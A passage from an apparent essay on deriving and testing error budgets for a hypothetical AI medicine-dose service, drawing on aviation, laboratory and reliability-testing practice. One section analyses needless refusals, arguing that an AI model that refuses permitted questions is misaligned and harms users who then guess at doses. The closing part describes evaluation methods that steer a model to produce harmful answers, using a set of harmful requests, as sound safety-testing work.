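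Good results for one group of users can also hide a fault that endangers another. In the eight-satellite example, a 25-metre error in the distance to one satellite changes the calculated height by only 4 metres, well within the 33.3-metre bound. For a user who has lost one of the other satellites, the same error changes it by 50 metres. Walter and colleagues examined 3,726 satellite geometries, and in all but two, the loss of satellites changed another satellite's influence by more than 40 per cent. They therefore recommend checking the individual distances as well as the final positions.

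Walter and colleagues concede that nobody can truly know the error distribution to a level of 10^-7. The panel relied on expert judgment, supported by physical knowledge of each source of error, data from extreme conditions, and simulation. Personal experience was little help, since one person will sample at most tens of thousands of approaches.

This argument relies largely on physics, which engineers can use to identify the worst conditions and to set upper bounds on the size of some errors. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much a change of wording can alter a language model's answer. An operator who adopted the figure of 10^-7 for AI answers would be using it without the reasoning that makes it credible.

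### Stored facts and their corruption

Pilots and navigation computers also depend on stored facts, such as the position of a runway's threshold. ICAO's standard for this information, Annex 15 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, sorts data into three classes by how likely a corrupted value is to put an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing at severe risk, with the potential for catastrophe. Older editions also gave each class a numerical integrity level, in effect the permitted probability of corruption.

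| Class | Probability of severe risk if someone uses a corrupted value | Former integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 × 10^-3 |
| Essential | Low | 1 × 10^-5 |
| Critical | High | 1 × 10^-8 |

These numbers no longer apply. ICAO's *Proposals for amendments to Annex 15* (2012) recommended deleting them because compliance had proved hard to demonstrate. Directly demonstrating a level of 10^-8 would require inspecting hundreds of millions of values. ICAO adopted the resulting amendment in March 2013, and it took effect that November. The sixteenth edition of the annex, *Aeronautical Information Services* (2018), defines the three classes only in words, and its text as amended to November 2025 still does.

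The proposal replaced the numbers with procedures that become stricter with each class. For routine data, organisations must avoid corruption during processing. For essential data, they must ensure that it doesn't occur at any stage. For critical data, they must also analyse the whole system for possible faults and add safeguards against them. Software standards similarly required rigour instead of a failure rate.

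A fact can have several uses, some more dangerous than others. EUROCONTROL (2014), the European air traffic organisation, sets the integrity level of each item by its most demanding use. Under that rule, a paracetamol entry that the dose service used for both adults and infants would need the protection appropriate to infants.

The classes concern corruption in handling, not whether the original value was correct. ICAO defines data integrity as the assurance that a value has not been lost or altered since its origination or an authorised amendment. It defines accuracy separately, as agreement with the true value. If a surveyor records a runway threshold 30 metres from its real position and every computer afterwards preserves the mistake exactly, the record has full integrity in this sense. Integrity has a wider meaning in satellite navigation, where it limits how far the position can be from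 the truth.

The cyclic redundancy check, a common safeguard, illustrates the limitation. The sender performs a calculation on the digits of a file and attaches the result, and the recipient repeats the calculation. The two results will almost certainly differ if a digit has changed on the way, but the check cannot detect a mistake the surveyor made before the file was sent. The dose service could use such a check to confirm that a reference text had reached the model intact, but not that the text was correct and current, or that the model had used it properly.

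### How far a laboratory result may be out

Every laboratory measurement has some error, so laboratory medicine limits its size. *Total allowable error* is the largest difference between a result and the true value that a laboratory or regulator will accept. It combines two kinds of error. *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction, as when an analyser reads 2 per cent high. *Imprecision* is the scatter among repeated measurements of the same sample. Laboratories usually express imprecision as a *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

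In the United States, regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments set error limits for many common tests. An outside body sends each laboratory samples with undisclosed values and compares the results with a target. Since January 2025, a glucose result must be within 8 per cent (previously 10) or 6 milligrams per decilitre of the target, whichever is larger. The limit for total cholesterol is 10 per cent.

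A laboratory normally passes with four acceptable results out of five, so these limits don't guarantee that every patient's result falls within them. The target is often the average result from participating laboratories, so the comparison may not reveal a bias they all share.

The *sigma metric* measures how comfortably a test stays within its limit:

sigma = (allowable error − |bias|) ÷ coefficient of variation.

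For a cholesterol test with an allowable error of 10 per cent, a bias of 2 per cent and a coefficient of variation of 2 per cent, sigma is (10 − 2) ÷ 2 = 4, which means the average result is four standard deviations from the nearer limit. Laboratories commonly regard a sigma of 6 as excellent and 3 as the minimum. A glucose test with the same bias and coefficient of variation has a sigma of 3 under the current 8 per cent limit but would have had 4 under the old 10 per cent limit, although its measurements are no worse.

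If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a sigma of 4 means that about 32 results in a million fall outside the limit. Many published tables give about 6,200 for the same score, nearly 200 times as many, because they assume that the average may drift by another 1.5 standard deviations. Neither figure includes blunders, such as swapping two patients' samples.

Blunders are the main concern for the dose service. A tenfold overdose would probably come from a misplaced decimal point or a confusion between two products rather than from random variation around the right dose, and the sigma metric would not show the risk of either mistake. Allowable error is still useful, because the operator could decide before testing how far a stated dose may differ from the reference without becoming dangerous.

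### Advice from emergency call-takers

The work of emergency call-takers is closer to that of the dose service, because they give spoken advice to members of the public they can't examine. Many follow scripted protocols from the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch. Reviewers listen to a sample of calls and grade departures from the script as minor, moderate, major or critical. A departure is critical if it could seriously endanger someone. Like a dangerous error, it counts whether or not anyone came to harm.

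The American Heart Association sets numerical goals for emergency calls about cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Call-takers should identify 75 per cent of all cases, and 95 per cent of those that they could have recognised from the call. They should give instructions for chest compressions in 75 per cent of the cases they identify. Correct advice is of little use if it comes too late, so the median time should be under 90 seconds to recognise the arrest and under 150 seconds to the first compression.

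A goal of 95 per cent allows call-takers to miss 1 recognisable arrest in 20. No navigation authority would accept that rate for misleading positions, but in these calls the patient is already dying, the caller may be panicking, and many bystanders would do nothing without instructions. The goals are meant to improve a difficult service. They don't show that a 5 per cent rate of dangerous errors would be tolerable when someone at home asks a routine question about a dose and could ring a pharmacist instead.

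Reviews of script compliance check only whether the call-taker followed the protocol, so other evidence is needed to show that the protocol gives good advice. A language model that writes a new reply each time has no fixed script to check against, so reviewers of the dose service would have to judge the content of each answer.

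## Setting an error budget for AI answers

An *error budget* is the number or rate of failures of a given severity that a service may produce over a stated period. The operator of the hypothetical dose service can derive one much as a chemical company sets the target for a pressure safeguard, by dividing the harm it will tolerate by the chance that a single failure leads to that harm. Every figure for the service is still an assumption.

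### From one injury a year to 50 errors

Suppose the service answers one million questions a year and the operator decides that it may cause at most one serious injury a year, on average. That is a risk of 10^-6 per question. If 100,000 people each ask ten questions a year, each person's annual risk of serious injury is 1 in 100,000. If one in ten of these injuries were fatal, each person's annual risk of death would be 1 in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

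Most dangerous errors injure nobody. The operator assumes that users fail to notice 80 per cent of them, that they act on 50 per cent of those they miss, and that 5 per cent of those actions cause a serious injury. The chance that a dangerous error injures someone is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.02,

or 1 in 50. The permitted rate of dangerous errors is

10^-6 ÷ 0.02 = 5 × 10^-5

per question asked, which is 1 in 20,000, or 50 a year.

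The rate is per question asked, so refused questions count in the total. If the service refused 40 per cent of questions and still made 50 dangerous errors, 1 in 12,000 of its answers would be dangerously wrong, but the expected number of injuries would still be one.

That number is only an average. If injuries happen independently, a service that uses its whole budget has a 37 per cent chance of causing no injuries in a given year, a 37 per cent chance of causing one, and a 26 per cent chance of causing two or more. To be 95 per cent sure of causing no more than one injury in a year, an operator would have to cut the budget to about 18 errors a year.

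### How far the assumptions move the budget

The table varies one assumption at a time, multiplying and dividing it by ten, with probabilities capped at 100 per cent.

| Assumption | Changed to | Dangerous errors permitted a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Serious injuries tolerated a year (1) | 0.1 | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| | 10 | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Errors that go unnoticed (80%) | 8% | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
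| | 100% | 40 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Unnoticed errors acted on (50%) | 5% | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| | 100% | 25 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Actions that injure (5%) | 0.5% | 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| | 50% | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |

Even if users never noticed an error, the budget would fall only from 50 to 40, because the operator already assumes they miss most errors. The chance of injury could rise much further, so an operator worried that its budget is too generous should study that factor first.

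Several modest mistakes in the same direction also compound. If the true probabilities were 90, 80 and 10 per cent, the budget would be about 14 errors a year. If all three were 100 per cent, it would be one error. If all three were a tenth of what the operator assumed, it would be 50,000 errors, or 1 question in 20.

The permitted rate also depends on how many questions the service receives. If the public asks ten million questions a year and the operator still tolerates only one injury, the service may make no more than 50 errors, so its permitted rate falls to 1 in 200,000.

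The available evidence on how people respond to AI advice does not give the probabilities that the operator needs. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with access to AI advice suspended judgment about 16 percentage points less often than people without it, and their accuracy was about 18 points lower. Higher stakes made no clear difference to either effect, so users of the dose service may not become more careful just because the question is about a medicine.

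In a survey for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 51 per cent of US adults said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. The similarity to the assumption that users act on 50 per cent of unnoticed errors is a coincidence, because the survey counted people who had relied on AI, not the share of its answers that they followed.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* describes a simulation of how often clinicians would accept an AI's recommendation. The predicted acceptance rate was lowest, at 42 per cent, for experienced clinicians doing simple tasks with an AI that is right half the time. It was highest, at 94 per cent, for novices doing complex tasks with an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. Members of the public are probably more like the novices. People in the simulation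 also relied more on a more accurate AI. A better model could therefore make fewer errors, but each error could be more likely to cause an injury because people would be more likely to act on it. The operator would then have to recalculate the error budget.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose 1 per cent of the questions, or 10,000 a year, are about infants, and all 50 dangerous errors occur in the answers to them. The service still meets its budget because the average error rate is 1 in 20,000, but the rate for questions about infants is 1 in 200.

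The number of injuries could also exceed the limit. The operator assumed that 5 per cent of actions following a dangerous error cause a serious injury, but a wrong dose is more likely to harm an infant. If the figure for infants is 25 per cent, each dangerous error has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1 chance of causing a serious injury, and the 50 errors would cause five such injuries a year.

The operator can prevent this by limiting the risk per question in every group:

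p(g) = 10^-6 ÷ h(g),

where h(g) is the chance that a dangerous error in group g causes a serious injury. For infants this gives 1 in 100,000, or one dangerous error in ten years. For everyone else the limit stays at 1 in 20,000. The engineers who built WAAS followed a similar principle when they applied their limit to the worst place and time that the system covered.

If a group is defined narrowly enough, a single error will exceed its error budget. A separate limit makes sense if there is reason to expect more errors or worse injuries in the group, and if the service can tell from a question that it concerns someone in the group. Infants, pregnant women and people with failing kidneys would qualify. Each extra limit is also harder to verify, because showing that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes far more than the 10,000 questions that parents of infants ask in a year.

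### Listing the ways an answer can go wrong

The operator needs a list of possible errors to decide which ones need their own limits. *Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis* (FMECA) is an established way to compile this list. A panel of experts lists the ways each part of a process could fail, called failure modes. The panel works out the effects of each mode and scores it for occurrence, severity and detectability, meaning how hard the failure would be to notice in time. The modes with the worst scores get attention first.

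The analysis can be useful before any failure occurs. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* concerns AI-written heart-scan reports for patients. Before the study began, the researchers identified three failure modes: invented clinical implications, omission of important changes over time, and misread numbers. One report later wrongly implied that the patient had received pacemaker treatment. But the method takes a lot of work, and *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* notes that it relies heavily on expert judgment.

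Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted FMECA to AI-written discharge summaries, which record a patient's hospital stay. An earlier review from the same Geneva group, *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, found that only six of the studies it covered (20 per cent) had analysed failures, and only one had examined the risk to patients. The review also cited a scheme for grading errors by risk, which Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*.

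The Geneva panel of eight experts from several disciplines defined 14 failure modes and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. The openly available model GPT-OSS 120B wrote 36 summaries from four patients' real records, and reviewers independently marked the failures in two rounds. Agreement improved between the rounds. Bednarczyk and colleagues describe it as moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present, and as good on severity and detectability. Usability scored 79.2 out of 100.

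These results suggest that experts can learn to apply the scales consistently. They don't show how often failures happen, because 36 summaries of four patients would almost certainly not include an error that affects 1 summary in 20,000.

Scores on a five-point scale are also a poor basis for arithmetic, yet many analysts rank failure modes by multiplying their scores for occurrence, severity and detectability. Suppose a panel for the dose service scores an invented citation for a correct dose at 5, 1 and 4, and an erroneous daily dose of methotrexate at 1, 5 and 4. Both products are 20, but only the methotrexate error is likely to kill anyone.

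For the worst failure modes, the operator would do better to estimate how many injuries each error causes on average. If half the people who act on the methotrexate error suffer a serious injury, instead of 5 per cent, each such error causes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 injuries. Two such errors a year use up 0.4 of the one injury the operator tolerates. The remaining 0.6 leaves room for 30 ordinary dangerous errors at 0.02 injuries each.

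### Budgets by risk class

A general scheme would save each operator from deriving its own error budget. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes such a scheme, with four classes of use, but it is the work of a single independent researcher and not an industry standard.

| Class | Examples | Weighted failures permitted per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filings | 1 |
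| Customer-facing | Customer service, product recommendations | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Internal search, document summaries | 20 |
| Experimental | Prototypes, research assistants | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. A service that has used less than 50 per cent of its budget is "healthy", and one that has used more than 100 per cent has breached it.

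Bajaj sensibly wants organisations to choose the class before the model, with lawyers and compliance staff involved, but the numbers are harder to defend. The dose service would presumably be decision-critical, which allows 1,000 weighted failures in a million questions. If each dangerous error counts as critical, the service could make 333 of them a year, which would cause between six and seven serious injuries at 0.02 injuries each. It could make 166 dangerous errors, more than three times the budget of 50, and still be "healthy".

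A more basic problem is that the weights count a critical failure as only six times as bad as a low one, so six answers with a misspelt brand name would use as much of the budget as one tenfold overdose. If the weights are meant to reflect harm, and a critical failure causes a serious injury 1 time in 50, a low one would have to cause one 1 time in 300, which is higher than any plausible estimate for a misspelt name. If the true figure were 1 in a million, the critical failure should count 20,000 times as much. In aviation, the permitted rates for minor and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of a million.

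Separate budgets for each severity, as in aviation, prevent a drop in spelling mistakes from offsetting a rise in overdoses. Mild weights might be justified because low-severity failures are more common and may share a cause with critical ones, so a rise in them can be an early warning. But an operator can also watch for that rise with separate budgets.

The worked example in the paper also contains a mistake. A credit service with 100,000 requests has one critical and one high-severity failure, a weighted total of 5. By Bajaj's formula it has used 5 per cent of its budget, but the table gives 50 per cent and the status "warning", which should start only at 80 per cent. The strictest failure rate, 0.1 per cent, is also weakly supported. Bajaj calls it consistent with the Basel rules for banks, but cites the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms instead. Bajaj lists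 calibration for healthcare as an open problem.

The scheme sets one budget for each use, so it would not reveal that errors were concentrated among infants, although Bajaj warns elsewhere that standard monitoring can miss failures that affect one group of users. The scheme also counts only observed failures, and 19 of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj classified had set off no alarm. A service with poor checks could therefore appear more reliable than one with good checks.

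### Better than what?

One injury a year is an absolute limit. A comparative rule, like the one used on French railways, could give a very different budget, depending on whether the operator compares the service with a pharmacist or with whatever the user would otherwise have done.

An absolute limit caps the total harm however many people use the service, but it can also rule out a service that would prevent injuries. Suppose that without the service, a million people would choose a dangerous dose 1,000 times a year, and that with it they would receive 100 dangerous answers a year, twice its budget. Closing the service would lead to at least 900 more dangerous doses a year, even if users would have followed every dangerous answer.

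Matching a pharmacist's error rate is an intuitive standard for a service that does part of a pharmacist's job, but it is less useful to a parent who can't reach a pharmacist at three in the morning. Equal error rates may also hide different patterns of harm. A pharmacist's misconception about a medicine affects the customers of one shop, while the same error in a model can affect everyone who asks about that medicine. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* raised this concern about systematic errors in breast screening. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) ask whether people would tolerate an AI that errs as often as humans but makes different mistakes.

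The reason to judge the service against what users would otherwise do is that an imperfect answer can be better than none. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, point out that even modest accuracy can save resources and widen access to care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study that tested this for clinicians by comparing visits with and without AI support. The operator of the dose service would need a similar comparison among members of the public.

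Such a comparison could still hide harm to some users. Suppose half of the million questions come from people who would otherwise have guessed, with a dangerous result 1 time in 100, and half from people who would have asked a pharmacist, with a dangerous result 1 time in 10,000. Without the service, there would be 5,050 dangerous results. A service whose answers led to a dangerous result 1 time in 1,000 would reduce the total to 1,000, but the people who would have asked a pharmacist would face ten times their previous risk.

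Much of the dispute is about whether an injury the operator causes should count for more than one it fails to prevent. People who think the two are equally bad will want to know what users would otherwise do. Those who put first the duty not to cause harm will prefer an absolute limit. In the last example, the operator could reduce the conflict by sending users to a pharmacist whenever they could reach one.

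### What error rates people say they would accept

In spring 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden. One scenario described a nurse who assesses patients with chest pain and refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies. The physicians wanted an AI to refer 95, and the general public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need it, and both groups wanted the AI to refer only 50. The other scenarios, on sore throats and heart tracings, produced similar results. Only 45 per cent of the physicians and 31 per cent of the public responded, so the results may not represent all physicians or adults in Sweden.

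Lenskjold and colleagues found a similar gap at a Copenhagen hospital, where an AI had misclassified the first patient assessed under a new system for knee arthritis. In an informal poll, 44 radiology staff accepted an average error rate of 6.8 per cent from AI and 11.3 per cent from humans. In an earlier validation, the algorithm had been wrong 13 per cent of the time and human readers 10 to 14 per cent, so neither met the standard the staff set for AI.

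A much larger survey of 3,086 people in Germany, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), did not find this double standard. Each respondent answered questions about either algorithms or human experts, assigned at random, predicting job suitability, reoffending and health behaviour. The error rates that people accepted did not differ consistently between the two. Respondents thought that about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, and the error rates they would accept were 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their own estimates.

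The study designs may explain part of the difference. The Danish staff gave a figure for humans before giving one for AI, and the Swedes saw the human result before setting a standard for AI. Either order invites people to demand that AI do better than humans. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is uncertain. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients cared more about the error rate and whether the result was checked than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

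People's behaviour can also differ from their stated views. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that most would trust only a human professional to adjust medicines or deal with concerns about them. Yet the Ohio State survey found that about half of adults had made important health decisions with AI alone.

These surveys can't supply an error budget for the dose service. The Danish staff would accept an error rate more than a thousand times as high as 1 in 20,000, but they were thinking of a diagnosis that is not life-threatening and on which experts often disagree. Respondents to the Swedish and German surveys gave numbers out of 100, so their smallest possible answer above zero was 1 per cent. Those who answered "none" may have meant never, or just less often than 1 in 100. The surveys are better evidence that people will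 object to an AI service that is clearly worse than the professional it replaces.

### The harm done by refusing

As Arvidsson told the University of Gothenburg, an AI that calls everyone sick never misses a serious disease but is useless. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of AI answers to medical questions, includes excessive caution among its error categories.

The harm from refusals can be estimated the same way as the harm from wrong answers. Suppose the dose service needlessly refuses 10 per cent of its questions, or 100,000 a year. If 20 per cent of those users then guess, 1 per cent of the guesses are dangerous, and 5 per cent of the dangerous guesses cause a serious injury, the refusals lead to ten serious injuries a year, compared with one from the 50 dangerous errors in the budget.

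On these assumptions, each needless refusal leads to 0.0001 injuries, so 200 of them do as much harm as one dangerous error. A filter that blocks ten dangerous answers a year prevents more injuries than it causes if it also blocks fewer than 2,000 sound ones. If it blocks 5,000 sound answers, it prevents 0.2 injuries a year but leads to 0.5. At night, when every refused user might have to guess, 40 needless refusals would do as much harm as one dangerous error.

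A user who is refused an answer is often no worse off than if the service had never existed. An operator accountable only for injuries caused by its answers therefore has little reason to count those that result from refusals, and a strong incentive to refuse difficult questions. To remove that incentive, the operator could set a second budget for needless refusals. It might allow 25 dangerous errors and 5,000 needless refusals a year, with each budget leading to half an injury a year on average.

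## Showing by test that an error rate is met

An error budget of 1 dangerous error in 20,000 questions is useful only if the operator can tell whether the service meets it. The most direct test is to ask the service a sample of realistic questions before launch and count the dangerous errors. Because these errors are rare, the sample has to be much larger than an ordinary benchmark.

### How many questions a test needs

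Suppose each answer is dangerous with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n answers contain no dangerous error is then (1 − p)^n. The operator doesn't want to approve a bad service by luck, so it makes n large enough that a service exactly at the limit would get through without an error only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The solution is n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. If p is 1 in 20,000, the dose service needs to answer about 60,000 representative questions without a dangerous error.

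If the test finds no failures, the *upper confidence bound* on the failure rate is 1 in 20,000 at 95 per cent confidence. An upper confidence bound is a value calculated from test results, and the true failure rate lies below it at a stated level of confidence. The 95 per cent describes the test, which would pass a service with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 or higher at most 1 time in 20. It is not the probability that this service meets its budget, because that also depends on how likely the service was to meet it before the test.

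A service can still pass with one dangerous error, but the required sample rises to about 95,000 because the 5 per cent must then cover the chance of exactly one error as well as the chance of none.

| Dangerous errors found | Questions needed for 95 per cent confidence | Questions needed for 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 92,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 133,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 | 168,000 |
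| 3 | 155,000 | 201,000 |

The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. If the operator stops at 60,000 questions when there are no errors but continues to 95,000 when there is one, a service exactly at the limit has two chances to pass and will do so about 7.6 per cent of the time. Testing successive versions until one passes has a similar effect. If five versions are all at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 23 per cent.

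The zero-failure test also rejects many good services. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* distinguishes the risk of accepting a bad system from the risk of rejecting a good one. A dose service with half the permitted error rate would pass only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74 per cent. A test of 95,000 questions that allowed one error would raise those figures to 31 and 92 per cent. An operator that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a service much better than its error budget requires, or an even larger test.

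A benchmark of a few hundred items can't provide this evidence. If the dose service answered 500 questions without a dangerous error, the upper bound on its dangerous error rate would be 3/500, or 1 in 167, which is consistent with 6,000 dangerous errors a year. A service with ten times its budgeted error rate would have a 78 per cent chance of answering all 500 questions without a dangerous error.

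Verifying the separate limit for infants takes 300,000 questions about infants, which is 30 years' worth at the rate parents ask them. The operator would have to write or simulate most of them and show that they resemble the ones parents ask.

### Rates too low to test

For aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, the same reasoning gives impossible numbers. That limit prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to ask how much anyone can learn from watching a system work perfectly. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

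t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

The observer therefore has even odds of seeing the system run without failure for as long as it already has. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which takes about 114,000 years on one system.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They considered a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as 10^-9 per hour. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

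Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to surface first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, its total running time was 22 times the average time between failures it had reached by then, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. There is also no upper limit on the damage a bad fix might do. If the operator of the dose service rewrites the model's instructions after a dangerous error, the clean answers from before the change are evidence about a different service.

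A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next project will reach its target. If eight previous projects using the same method all reached theirs, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90 per cent. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

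The dose service is easier to test because its permitted error rate is much higher and its operator can test many copies at once. Butler and Finelli allow for this exception. They calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their strict requirement needs only about 16 days of testing. They add that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. If a pharmacist spent three minutes on each of the dose service's 60,000 answers, the checking would take 3,000 hours.

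Even a successful test leaves a lot of uncertainty about the coming year. If an observer has seen 60,000 error-free answers and knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied to questions instead of hours, puts the chance that the next million will all be error-free at about 6 per cent.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The 3/p rule uses only the test results. Bayesian methods combine those results with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed about the failure rate before the test. They give the probability that the service meets its budget, given the prior and the test results, which is closer to what most people want to know.

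The prior is often a Beta distribution, which works like a set of imaginary earlier test results. An assessor whose prior is equivalent to 20,000 error-free answers needs only 40,000 real ones to reach 95 per cent confidence. If the prior is equivalent to 59,000, about 1,000 real ones are enough, but almost all of the confidence comes from the prior. In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before the first failure essentially has to believe the claim already.

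Assessors can seldom justify the exact shape of a prior. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only a few beliefs that they can defend. The method then finds the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs, as Salako and Zhao explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

Suppose the operator of the dose service is 90 per cent sure, from earlier evidence, that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 200,000, and will commit itself to nothing else. The worst prior puts that 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 200,000. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 20,000, where a service that breaks its budget is most likely to survive the test. After n clean answers, the probability that the service meets its budget is at least

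0.9 × (1 − 1/200,000)^n ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 1/200,000)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 1/20,000)^n].

This reaches 95 per cent after about 17,000 clean answers. If the operator had been only 50 per cent sure, it would need about 65,000, which is more than the 3/p rule requires. The method therefore saves testing only when the earlier evidence is strong.

In this example, a dangerous error during the test can destroy confidence that no number of later answers without one can restore. The operator's stated belief is compatible with a prior that puts the whole 90 per cent on the service being perfect. One error rules out perfection, and all the remaining probability lies above the limit. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports the same effect for some sets of beliefs. In other cases, after a few failures, the conservative method needed roughly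 ten times as many demands as a Beta prior.

An operator could avoid this result by stating further beliefs, for example that the service is very unlikely to be perfect, which seems easy to defend for a language model. But each added belief needs its own evidence, and an operator that adds beliefs after seeing an error is choosing them to get the answer it wants.

### Testing the right mix of questions

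These sample sizes assume that the test questions follow the operational profile. A service may stay within its error budget when few questions concern children but exceed it when many do. If the test has the wrong mix of questions, making it larger gives a more precise estimate but does not correct the bias.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues account for the mix in a method called HIP-LLM, where HIP stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability". The assessor divides the questions into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Results from one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when some have little data. The method then weights each subdomain by its share of use.

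The "imprecise" part deals with doubtful priors. The assessor gives a range for each belief instead of one value, and the method reports a range of conclusions. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10. A single Beta prior with both parameters set to 2 gives an estimated probability of heads of 0.36. If each parameter can lie anywhere from 1 to 3, the estimate can lie anywhere from 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match its own formula.)

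GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on BoolQ, a reading set of yes-or-no questions, and 55.2 per cent on RACE-H, a reading set of multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 90.0 per cent on BoolQ and 84.0 per cent on RACE-H. The averages below weight these scores by the three mixes that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried.

| Share of questions from RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
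|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 87 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 51.7 per cent | 72 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 59 per cent | 85 per cent |

The models are almost equal when there are few RACE-H questions and 26 points apart when there are many. A buyer who knew only one average could easily pick the wrong model.

GPT-4o's low score may be a mistake, though. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0 per cent on RACE-H, and the paper's description of its own graphs ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on those questions. The arithmetic of the mix would still hold even if the score is wrong, but the example is weak evidence about GPT-4o itself.

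HIP-LLM also hasn't been tested at failure rates as low as the dose service needs. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6 per cent and 19,000 sampled answers, the choice of prior made little difference to the estimates. At the dose service's permitted rate, 19,000 answers would contain about one dangerous error, so the prior would still have a large influence.

### Searching where failures are likely

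Testing questions in proportion to their use is wasteful if the operator already suspects that some kinds are risky. *Importance sampling* tests those kinds more often, then corrects for this by weighting each failure by that kind of question's share of real use divided by its share of the test.

Suppose risky questions, such as those about children's syrups, methotrexate and failing kidneys, make up 2 per cent of real use, and the operator fills half of a 20,000-question test with them. Each dangerous error on a risky question then has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, and each one on any other question has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96. If the test finds ten dangerous errors, all on risky questions, the estimated overall rate is 10 × 0.04 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 50,000.

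That apparent margin doesn't show that the budget is met, because the other 98 per cent of use has had only 10,000 test questions. With no errors among them, the upper bound on their error rate is 3 in 10,000, about six times the permitted rate. The operator has plenty of evidence about the risky questions but needs more about the rest. Zhao makes the general point that weighting can't replace observations from regions that the test left out.

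Errors may also be rare on a single question, because a language model may answer it correctly a thousand times and then get it wrong. Several methods from 2026 estimate how often this happens without asking the question millions of times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one in which researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it.

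Importance sampling can considerably reduce the number of answers a test needs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 answers per question agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 for most questions. The questions came from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests.

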